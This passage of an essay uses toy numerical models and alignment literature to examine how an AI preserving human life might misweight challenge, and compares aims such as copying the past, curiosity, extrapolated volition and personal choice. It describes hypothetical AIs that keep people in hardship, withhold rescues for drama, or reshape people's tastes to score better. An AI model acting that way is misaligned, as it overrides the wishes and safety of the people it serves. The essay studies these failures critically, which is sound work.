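| 1.1 | 11 | 49.5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
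| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −150 |

In the model, an AI that overweights challenge by a tenth deprives people of only 1% of the best possible value. But doubling the weight loses as much as ignoring challenge altogether, and tripling it is far worse. Overweighting can do more harm than neglect because a life can't contain less than no challenge, while the model sets no upper limit on it.

The model also gives everyone the same tastes. Suppose instead that the 10 in the first term is 5 for half the population and 15 for the other half. An AI that gave everyone a challenge of 10 would have the average right, but each person would fall 12.5 short of their best life. They would lose the same amount if they all wanted 10 and the AI chose 5 or 15.

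### Why excess could be worse than the model suggests

In the table, *k* = 0 and *k* = 2 are equally bad. But if the extra challenge is dangerous, *k* = 2 is worse, because death is permanent. Suppose *V* is the value of one year, and people live with the wrong setting for ten years before somebody corrects it. Each survivor then has 40 good years left, worth 50 each, for a total of 2,000. If everyone survives too little challenge but too much challenge kills one person in ten, the average per person is 2,000 in the first case and 1,800 in the second.

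The model also assumes that the AI knows the true value of every amount of challenge. An AI that learned from text would know mainly about the amounts people have tried. Suppose it has read about lives with challenge levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are worth 18, 32, 42 and 48. The straight line 10 + 5*c* predicts 20, 30, 40 and 50, each off by 2. But a straight line has no peak, so an AI that trusted it would add as much challenge as it could. At *c* = 30, the line predicts a value of 160, but the true value is −150.

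The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem, known as extremal Goodhart, in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. Two sets of values can agree closely in familiar cases, but an AI that searches much harder, over a much larger range, may find cases where they disagree. People have written a great deal about wars and expeditions, but there are no first-hand accounts of living in a civilisation that a superintelligence made as challenging as physics allows.

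The damage from the straight line depends on how much power the AI has. If the AI could only choose among the kinds of life it had read about, it would pick *c* = 8, which is worth 48 and is nearly the best.

It would also help if the AI's estimates were accurate for every possible life. If they were never wrong by more than 2, the AI could at worst overrate its own choice by 2 and underrate the best one by 2, so people would lose at most 4. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of research on this problem, accepts that such a guarantee would rule out the worst outcomes but doubts that anyone could provide one, because a change in how the AI values a few unusual situations would be enough to break it.

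*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument, which includes a railway example. An AI controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. It agrees with the humans about three of them, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Because it picks the setting with the highest score, it causes the collision despite agreeing about the other three. An AI might similarly agree with people about 999,999 out of a million possible futures, but give its highest score to the remaining one, humanity's heroic last stand.

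Cross and colleagues also study something closer to overweighting. They define a "tradeoff proxy" as a set of values that includes everything people care about and always counts more of each thing as better, but may trade one thing for another at different rates than people would. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. On a fixed budget, it can serve a few excellent meals or many bad ones, and with some tradeoff proxies it would give up satisfaction completely.

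They prove a result for worlds with limited amounts of each good. For any outcome in which nobody could have more of one good without having less of another, some tradeoff proxy makes that outcome the AI's favourite. So if the most challenging possible world is very unsafe, an AI that cares about both challenge and safety could still choose it.

The proof shows that such values exist, but not how likely training is to produce them. Cross and colleagues would like to estimate this, but assuming that training favours simple values doesn't settle it, because the answer can be as high or as low as one likes depending on how one measures simplicity. They suggest that developers consider AIs that don't maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose from among the better actions instead of always taking the best. Without an estimate of the likelihood, their result is a reason not to rely on roughly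 correct values in an extremely powerful AI, but it doesn't give us reason to expect disaster from an adviser that likes challenge a little too much.

### Mistaking the struggle for the reward

An AI could also put the extra weight on the wrong part of a good experience. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when an AI assumes people want something for its own sake, though they want it only as a means to something else. In their simplest example, the only way to reach a very rewarding state is through an unpleasant one, and a long ordinary stretch follows before the next attempt.

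Suppose that every 100 days contain 98 ordinary days worth 0, one day of hardship worth −1 and one day of triumph worth 20, for a total of 19. Now suppose an AI scores the day of hardship as +1, an error of only 2, because people speak so warmly of it afterwards. It would value the usual 100 days at 21 and 100 straight days of hardship at 100. It would therefore keep people in hardship permanently, and every 100 days would actually be worth −100 to them.

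Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible result in their example. They also show that a common way of learning values from people's choices can cause the confusion, because people choose partly based on what they expect to come later. They expect the problem to arise in more realistic settings but haven't proved that it does.

Stories seem likely to encourage the same mistake. A climber writing a memoir of a hard climb praises the cold and the fear partly because he reached the top. If the AI could grant the triumph whenever it liked, it would have no reason to prolong the hardship, but then the triumph wouldn't be much of an achievement.

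### A future that repeats its best moment

An AI that gave novelty no weight could go just as badly wrong in the other direction. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds one very good experience and replays it forever. Small variations would not fix this. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that a level of Super Mario Brothers is still the same level if the pixels change colour slightly each time.

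Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave the future with nothing worthwhile in it, although losing a single value would not always ruin the future.

Whether that is right depends on how values combine. *V*(*c*) measures only what challenge contributes to a life. Suppose that love, pleasure, beauty and everything else are worth another 100. If we add the two, a life without challenge is worth 100, compared with 150 for the best life. That is a serious loss, but most of the value remains. If we multiply them, a life without challenge is worth nothing. The essay's argument works only if values combine in a way closer to multiplication. This is plausible for an endlessly repeated moment, because someone who lives the same instant forever can't learn anything or get to know anyone. It's much less plausible for an ordinary comfortable life without difficult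 projects.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives a mathematical basis for the fear of leaving a value out. When resources are limited, an AI that maximises only some of the things people value pushes the others down to their lowest possible level, because resources spent on them don't increase what it maximises.

How much this matters depends on how low that level is. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows this with a small example. A world contains *x* units of happiness and *y* of beauty, and its value is *x* + *y*. Limited resources require that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> be no more than 20. The best such world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that counts only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and leaves no beauty. That makes the world worse if it began with 3 of each, but slightly better if it began with 2 of each, because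 beauty can't fall below zero. By the same reasoning, an AI that ignored challenge but ended hunger and disease might still improve most people's lives a good deal.

Another objection is that Yudkowsky's examples are unusually drastic. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that they are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. They remove boredom, contact with reality or consciousness entirely. An AI with *k* = 0.9 hasn't removed anything, and people lose 1% in the model. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky suggests that even small changes to an exact specification of happiness would make its value fall rapidly, but the examples in *Value is Fragile* don't support that stronger claim.

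Some of Carlsmith's friends say they would be content with a universe that repeats the best experiences. He argues that if values were so fragile that any small difference ruined everything, those friends would be nearly as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that cared only about making paperclips, and many other people would be equally dangerous to one another. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do much better than that. So either small differences in values matter less than the fragility argument implies, or people need some further reason to trust one another with that much power.

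Another reply to the essay is that any intelligent mind will keep boredom because it needs to explore. Section four covered Yudkowsky's answer, that an efficient explorer eventually stops. This answer is weaker for an AI with rivals, since an AI that stopped looking for better methods could lose to one that kept looking. But the AI's own need for novelty would not give people any, because it could invent new factories and weapons forever while keeping people in the same repeated moment.

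### Correcting too far

Developers who try to remove an AI's taste for drama could push it toward this opposite error. Suppose that training on text leaves the AI with *k* = 1.2. In the model, people then get 48 out of a possible 50. The developers notice the bias and halve the weight to 0.6, and people get 42. The developers were right about the direction of the error, but they corrected it so far that the loss quadrupled from 2 to 8.

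A correction helps only if it brings *k* closer to 1, so developers need to know roughly how large the bias is before they remove it, and nobody has measured it well. Post-trained models already tend to write placid stories. If that tendency carries over to their choices, *k* may be below 1 in some models before any correction.

A correction can also penalize genuine challenge. Raters who marked down every description of danger, quarrels and failure would also mark down many descriptions of expeditions, exams and chess finals. It would be safer to mark down only harm that adds nothing to the challenge, like the feud on section two's island.

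Too little challenge might be easy to fix, because bored people complain and look for challenges such as climbing, unless someone has removed their capacity for boredom. *Value is Fragile* warns that some lost values would never return, because nobody would be left who wanted them back. The discussion in *Against Against Boredom* brings up Chesterton's fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove something until they understand why it is there. It also offers a simpler reason to leave boredom alone, which is that a world can contain plenty of interesting things to do.

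### Four tests for a learned preference

Nobody can read *k* off an AI directly. But an AI gives evidence about it whenever it chooses between futures, and four questions help to show whether a preference is distorted:

1. Do the people who live that way endorse it?
2. Would a harmless challenge serve as well?
3. Does the preference weaken once there is enough?
4. Do those who gain also bear the cost?

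The second question resembles one that Marklund and colleagues ask about Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An AI that sees people facing danger likewise needs to know whether they want the danger itself or something that comes with it.

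An AI that overvalues challenge can easily pass the third question. In the model, a little more challenge is worth 10 − *c* per unit to people, and an AI with *k* = 1.5 scores it as 15 − *c*. The AI's preference for more challenge weakens as *c* rises, but it reaches zero at *c* = 15, while people's reaches zero at *c* = 10. The AI that trusted the straight line would fail, because it scores every further unit at 5. To catch the more moderate error, researchers would have to compare the point at which the AI stops preferring more challenge with the point at which people do.

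The fourth question matters because an AI can care about everyone and still sacrifice some of them. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests that the separate things an AI values could be the interests of individual people. An AI could then value every person's good and still accept a large loss to one person for a small gain to another.

A fair survey of attitudes to a war would include the people in an army's path as well as the veterans who might say they wouldn't have missed it, and it would still leave out the dead. Citizens who fight off an invasion may fully endorse fighting, but most would surely have preferred no invasion. Courage and comradeship are real goods, but team sports and hard expeditions provide a good deal of both. An AI that still preferred the war when these were available would be favouring the danger itself. It would also fail the third test if it thought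 that a century full of difficult and absorbing work still needed a war. The harm may also fall on people other than those who benefit, as when a general becomes famous through a war that killed conscripts and children.

Climbers plan and pay for their mountaineering expeditions and often want to go again, so endorsement is strong, at least among those who survive. Asking climbers before they leave also includes those who later die.

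Many climbers would refuse to swap a mountain for an indoor wall, however difficult, because they want to climb something real. But they also check the forecast and carry ropes, which suggests they would accept a safer mountain if it were just as hard and real. An AI that shared their values would want better forecasts and quicker rescues, while one with a taste for drama might withhold them because they made the climb less gripping.

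Climbers also come home and rest. An AI that sent them straight back up, or prescribed mountaineering for everyone, would fail the third test. The expedition mostly passes the fourth, because the climbers take most of the risk themselves. But porters and rescuers take some too, and a porter with no other way to earn a living has not agreed to it as freely as the climbers have.

In a quiet village, the same questions can reveal an AI that has overcorrected. Many villagers may endorse their lives, and their endorsement counts for more if they have lived elsewhere. A bored sixteen-year-old may not endorse hers. A hill race or a chess club would give her something difficult to do without spoiling the village for anyone else, so an AI that discouraged either would be protecting quietness rather than the villagers.

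Quiet, too, should lose some of its appeal once people have had enough of it. An AI that scored the fiftieth uneventful year as highly as the first, regardless of how the villagers felt, would be close to favoring one moment repeated forever. Not every routine is a concern, though, since a man can eat the same bread every morning for fifty years and still look forward to it. The fourth test would be whether the people who enjoy the village's peace also share the burden of keeping it. They don't if daughters have to stay at home to nurse their parents while everyone else enjoys the calm.

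A powerful AI could pass the first test by changing the people instead of the plan. It might bring up a generation that loved war, or one that never felt bored, and either would sincerely endorse its life. The test should therefore be given to people whose tastes the AI has not yet shaped, before it makes the change.

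## What a faithful preserver of human life should aim for

The four tests in section eight can expose a distorted preference, but an AI that passed them all would still need an aim. Several aims sound like reasonable ways to preserve human life, but their differences become clear once an AI has to run an actual place.

Imagine a harbour town of 1,000 people. In the past fifty years it has had a fire that killed 40 people, a long quarrel with a neighbouring town about fishing grounds, and about 18,000 days on which nothing much happened. The library has 30 books about the town, 12 of them about the fire and 9 about the quarrel. Half the residents like a quiet life and half want something difficult to do. A superintelligent AI will look after the town for the next fifty years.

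### Copying the past

An AI that tried to reproduce life as the books depict it would fill 70% of the town's time with fires and feuds. Nobody defends this as an aim, though an AI could drift into it through the value error from section one. The books contain most of the remedy, since their authors presumably make clear that they wish the fire had never happened. An AI that pays attention to those wishes is asking what people want instead of copying the text.

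Copying life as people lived it would at least get the proportions right. Karnofsky's point in section five, that people value more about their lives than anyone could list, is also a serious argument for copying. A copy would keep everything they value, including habits nobody has thought to write down, such as stopping to talk on the harbour steps. An AI that rebuilt the town from a list of known values would lose whatever the list left out.

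But the copy would also include another fire and another 40 deaths. How often something happened shows what people put up with as well as what they wanted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives ageing as an example. He calls the present background rule, that people grow weaker and sicker and then die, the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. A copy would preserve injustices too, so an AI that had faithfully copied American life since 1800 would still be enforcing slavery.

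The past works better as a starting point. The AI could leave the town as it is until people object to something. It would remove the fire hazards at once and keep the harbour steps. But it would need to know whose objections count and what to do when people disagree.

### Keeping people because they are interesting

In 2023, just after starting the AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed an aim that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. He said that a "maximally curious" AI, one that tried to understand the universe, would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He thought this aim was better than programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

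In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with that last point but replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies are rarely better off for it. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. In the harbour town, 500 people would be miserable for the sake of a better experiment. The AI might also decide that it could study people with fewer resources by simulating them, or that the most complex thing about humans was how their fingerprints form.

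A defender of Musk could answer that an AI curious about natural human life would leave people alone, because interfering would spoil what it wanted to study. This better version of the idea rules out the control group, but it also rules out fire prevention. An observer who wanted to see how the town coped with the next fire would have a reason to let it burn.

An observer also loses interest as it learns. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats and, once they had seen what happened, went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI watching its ten-thousandth quiet Sunday in the town would learn almost nothing, even though the people having lunch could be enjoying it as much as ever. To stay interested, the AI would eventually have to change what happens there. So curiosity could push an AI toward eventful futures even if its training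 text had not biased it that way.

Musk may have meant only that curiosity would lead an AI to keep humanity alive, and for a while it might. But developers might not be able to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Alexander points out that an AI rewarded for curious behaviour might become curious only about things that already exist. It could then forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it was studying.

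*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what became of xAI's related plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. The company told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk has since said that rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem, which he traced to the underlying model. The episode is weak evidence about what a truly curious AI would do, but good evidence that an AI can end up with a different character from the one its developer wanted.

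### Giving people what they ask for

The town's residents could tell the AI what they want. This treats them as the authority on their own lives and needs no theory of what makes life good. But the surveys in section seven gave quite different impressions depending on whether people had to choose one kind of life or could pick features from a list, so two honest polls of the town could result in different instructions for the AI.

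People can also ask for the wrong thing. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it's in box B. Handing him box A does what he said without giving him what he wanted. A helper who knows better could tell Fred, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Telling him works only if he listens, but it's the only option that leaves the decision with him. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred never learns that he was wrong.

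Yudkowsky thinks a person helping someone else should go no further than the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are unreliable judges of what others would want and too inclined to interfere. Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule is safe for something as powerful as a genie. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky thinks that would be morally little different from shooting Fred.

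### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This means roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

Another example about Fred shows how this differs from giving people what they ask for. Fred wants to murder Steve because he hates him, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. His extrapolated volition therefore doesn't include the murder. Likewise, a fisherman in the harbour town who wants the quarrel to continue might be ashamed of this once he had calmed down.

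How far the AI should trust such a prediction depends on its "distance", "spread" and "muddle". Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts themselves, as when someone won't want a banana if they get one but will complain if they don't. William James may have been muddled in this sense, since he enjoyed his calm week at Chautauqua and then longed for something savage.

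How strongly people hold a preference matters, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If 600 people in the town vaguely wanted more excitement and 100 firmly refused to live through a war, the 100 could win.

People's wiser future selves would also find it easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

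The same rule would help with drama by guarding against both of the errors in section eight. Even if an AI predicted that the townspeople would one day be grateful for a harsh century, it would have no right to impose one. If it predicted that they would bitterly regret losing their capacity for boredom, it should refuse to remove that capacity.

Yudkowsky treated these ideas as provisional. He says in the text that it went out of date within two days, and he reclassified the rules about starting and stopping as features people might want in a good place to live, which didn't have to be part of the AI's original design. He intended extrapolated volition as a way to ask humanity what it wanted, and humanity might want to replace extrapolated volition with something else.

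One objection is that learning more can change what people care about, as well as how they pursue it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end up empty. If the hunter received the scientist's education, he might lose interest in becoming chief. It isn't obvious that his new wishes should overrule his old ones.

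Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It tells him that this is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and is probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. This other self might have seen something precious that he can't see, or it might have turned into an alien.

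Carlsmith suspects there may be no fact about which it is. People have a tangle of conflicting inclinations rather than a fixed list of goals that reflection could reveal, so what they end up valuing depends partly on how they reflect, and perhaps on the order in which they learn things. He imagines a novel that contains no errors but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and would answer differently after reading it. Asking which method of reflection people would approve of once they had reflected doesn't help much, because even brainwashing can produce people who approve of brainwashing.

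To work out what the fisherman would want if he knew more, an AI with a taste for drama has to decide what to tell the imagined fisherman, and in what order. If it gave him the 12 books about the fire and the memoirs of old wars, the process meant to correct the bias in the text could reintroduce it.

Still, people's reflective selves could agree on some important points even if they disagreed about a great deal. Carlsmith notes that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats or spend their resources on eating bricks. The residents' ideal selves might never agree on how much adventure is best, but hardly any of them would want another fire. So reflection seems much more useful for ruling things out than for deciding how lively the AI should make ordinary days. Carlsmith ends up treating his imagined selves as advisers, and thinks he still has to choose how far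 to listen to them.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to check the AI's answer before it takes effect. The judge would look at the predicted future and say only yes or no. But he is certain that something in even the best future would horrify people today, much as modern America would have horrified most Americans in 1800. A judge might also veto a good future because it looked dull from outside, as utopias do to many people.

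### Letting people choose their own mixture

Every aim so far looks for one answer to give the whole town. Suppose that two of the residents, Ruth and Owen, differ in how much they like challenge. In a variant of section eight's model, a life with an amount *c* of challenge is worth

$$V_a(c) = ac - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

to a person whose taste for challenge is *a*. The best amount for each person is *c* = *a*, which is worth *a*²/2. Ruth has *a* = 4, so her best life is worth 8. Owen has *a* = 16, and his is worth 128. These figures measure only what challenge adds to each life, so they don't show that Owen has the better life overall.

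An AI that gave them both the average, *c* = 10, would leave Ruth with 40 − 50 = −10 and Owen with 160 − 50 = 110. Each would be 18 short of their own best. Ruth would also be worse off than with no challenge, which is worth 0 to her.

The loss from the wrong amount is always (*c* − *a*)²/2. If half the town is like Ruth and half is like Owen, the best single amount the AI could choose is 10, and everyone still loses 18.

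People make mistakes when they choose for themselves, too. Suppose Ruth and Owen grew up on the same adventure stories and each asks for 8. Ruth gets 0 and Owen gets 96, slightly less in total than the 100 they would have had if the AI had imposed 10 on both. A single choice made in ignorance can turn out worse than a well-informed plan. But by the end of the year Ruth is exhausted and Owen is restless. She tries 5, he tries 13, and they get 7.5 and 123.5, for a total of 131 out of a possible 136. So the case for choice depends heavily on people being able to try things and change their minds.

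An AI that knew everyone's tastes exactly could assign Ruth 4 and Owen 16 without asking them. One that had learned mainly from text would probably understand Owen better than Ruth, because people write fewer memoirs about quiet evenings than about voyages. And a voyage an AI assigned to Owen would be a challenge in the sense of section two only if he agreed to it.

An AI that lets people choose could still prevent fires, cure diseases and make sure that both kinds of life are available. This is close to Yudkowsky's description of a nice place to live, where the AI sets a few background rules that people can understand instead of optimising the details of each life.

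But some choices depend on other people. Owen can't race alone, and Ruth can't have a quiet street if her neighbours hold a drumming festival. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that utopia would consist of many communities, each with its own way of life. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, calls this arguably the closest thing to a consensus among the research communities that write about good futures after advanced AI. The harbour town could have a racing quarter and a quiet quarter.

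Ramsahoye describes two ways such an arrangement might fail. If ideas and people move freely and communities can't maintain their own cultures, one culture could replace all the others. If every community seals itself off, people can't leave the one they were born in. The taste for a good story adds another risk, because the racing quarter would produce better stories than the quiet one and so might attract more newcomers than its way of life deserved. Letting people visit before they move would help.

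### Where choice runs into trouble

The model also gives a preserver a reason to change people's tastes. If the AI raised Ruth's *a* from 4 to 16, her best life would go from 8 to 128, and she would happily choose it. At an *a* of 100, it would be worth 5,000. An AI that maximised these scores and could edit tastes would make everyone in town fanatical about adventure. With a different formula, it might make them all love sitting still. Ramsahoye warns that closed communities could design members who would never want to leave, and an open door would be no use to them.

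Even schools and neighbours influence people, so no preserver could avoid doing so altogether. Carlsmith discusses one possible sign of illegitimate influence, that the method would have worked whatever it was trying to instil. A device that could make Ruth love either war or knitting would fail this test. But so would most people's affection for their home town, because they would have grown fond of a different one if born there. A more practical rule would be that the AI influences tastes only in ways people can see and argue with, and judges any change by the tastes they had beforehand. Under this rule, Ruth could still take sailing lessons if she wanted to become more adventurous.

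Children can't choose in advance how to grow up. Yudkowsky raises this as a difficulty for an AI that treats each individual only according to their own extrapolated wishes. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so such an AI might turn it into an enormously capable infant. He suspects that most people's extrapolated wishes would require a normal childhood for children, though he admits that later generations might think this wrong.

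So adults have to choose for children, and they can't be neutral. A child in the racing quarter will grow up around boats. But adults can keep the other life open to children, perhaps by offering every sixteen-year-old a year in the other quarter. This would still favour the familiar life, but parents have always had that kind of power, and a year away is more than most children have had.

People who aren't born yet can't object. If Ruth's generation had the AI make the town quiet forever, later residents would be bound by the wishes of people who had died. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes Thomas Jefferson on this point. Jefferson held that the earth "belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. An expiry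 date would let future people change the arrangements they inherit, though they still wouldn't have chosen them.

Owen's choices can also put others at risk. He gains 18 by going from *c* = 10 to 16, but if his winter voyages leave the volunteer lifeboat crew worse off by 30 in total, the town as a whole loses. An AI that supplied an unmanned lifeboat could prevent most of the crew's loss, and a good many conflicts between adventure and safety might be resolved similarly. A feud is different because it needs an enemy, though it becomes a contest if the enemy agrees to take part and nobody else gets hurt.

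The preserver should let people affect each other without consent unless the harm is serious. Yudkowsky calls the possibility of such effects a deep part of human existence and thinks most people might want to keep it. Somebody who opens a better bakery hurts the existing baker, and somebody who turns down a marriage proposal may hurt the suitor much more. A town that prevented both would be very lonely. Residents will have to keep arguing about which harms count as serious.

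### Challenges that a protector could end

Suppose Owen sails alone across a stormy sea, and the AI could calm the waves at any time. The water and his sailing are real, unlike in Nozick's experience machine. But if the AI has secretly arranged for him to arrive whatever he does, his skill makes no difference to whether he arrives, just as it wouldn't in the machine.

Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* examines this kind of help with an example about money. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your work made no difference, because if you had stayed in bed the AI would have given you the whole million. If *e* is what you earn, its policy leaves you with

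$$F_1(e) = \max(e,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$$

and below a million, earning more gets you nothing. Now suppose that the AI gives you a million at the start and then leaves you alone. You end up with

$$F_2(e) = 1{,}000{,}000 + e$$

and every dollar you earn is an extra dollar. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much money but taken away less of your control over your life.

The essay admits that, awkwardly, it seems to make the value of a $250 gift depend on how the AI decided to give it. One reader suggested that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, which the two formulas describe. For Owen, this means the AI can protect him from some outcomes and leave others up to him. If it always saves him from drowning but lets him lose the race, the race is still a real challenge, and few sailors would object to the added safety.

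But people who expect to be rescued may stop trying. *Free to Optimize* compares them to some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, who have plenty to do but little reason to do it. The AI could help secretly, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The secret would also be hard to keep, because people in a harbour town would start to wonder why nobody had drowned in thirty years.

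Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. People pray to gods but not to gravity, because they know gravity acts on everyone alike. Instead, they learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly. He sees a similar benefit in judges following precedent, since it lets people plan. On this approach, the AI might make the town's sea one in which nobody drowns and leave everything else about sailing to the sailors.

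A reader objected that the improvements people want are too complicated to work like gravity. A rule that saves drowning sailors needs something to recognise them, so there would still be a mind behind it, perhaps an alien one. That seems right, but it may not matter much. Swimmers know what a lifeguard will do without knowing how the lifeguard's brain works, and they don't have to win the lifeguard's favour to be rescued.

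Keeping people from drowning also doesn't require making them depend on machines for everything. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Living By Your Own Strength*, our ancestors strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas modern people rely on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. Civilisation currently needs that specialisation, but a society with power to spare could give some of it up. Owen might like to build his own boat, but Ruth should still be able to have one that simply works if she prefers.

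### Keeping options open

If nobody knows the right aim, a preserver could try to keep the possibilities open. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, uses "viatopia" for a stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares the situation to that of travellers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

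Viatopia is a response to two other approaches. One is to design a perfect society and aim for it. MacAskill thinks this has a terrible record, because every generation's utopias have appalled its descendants. The other is to solve urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when advanced AI brings many huge problems at once. A viatopia would instead have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also help people reflect on their values.

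In his earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests practical steps, including preventing AI-enabled autocracy, delaying the division of resources in space, and slowing any period in which AI improves AI very rapidly. New laws and institutions could also expire after, for example, 20 years unless people renewed them. His precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started after five years. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in signing the first agreements because they were temporary.

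Whether to wait depends on whether a decision is reversible and how confident people are. Suppose the harbour town is considering whether to have the AI remove boredom permanently. With invented numbers, this would be worth 10 a year to each resident if it is a good idea and −10 a year if it is a bad one, for fifty years. If *p* is the chance that it's a good idea, acting now is worth

$$500p - 500(1-p) = 1000p - 500$$

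The town could instead wait ten years, learn from volunteers who try a reversible version whether the change is good, and go ahead only if it is. Waiting is worth 400*p*, so acting now is better only if *p* is above 5/6. Few people could be that sure about boredom, but almost everyone could be that sure about fire prevention. The town could also undo fire prevention if it turned out badly, so the AI should start on it immediately.

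The calculation assumes that ten years will reveal the answer. If the residents learn nothing, they have only delayed the decision. Waiting may also be hard. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best future would be. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's objection that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war. A preserver that enforced such a pause would close off many options to keep others open.

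A preserver also has to decide which options are worth keeping. An AI that only counted options might keep weapons so that war remained possible. MacAskill avoids this by including low catastrophic risk and the avoidance of war among the things a society needs, but he has then already taken a side on whether a good future needs real danger.

So keeping options open postpones the question of how much challenge human lives should contain in the very long run, as MacAskill intends, but people still have to decide how to live in the meantime. If the town enforced calm for 20 years while humanity thought things over, Owen could be thirty at the start and fifty at the end. His voyages close off nobody else's future, so he doesn't need to wait. But changes that people couldn't undo, such as removing their boredom or making the quiet quarter permanent, should wait.
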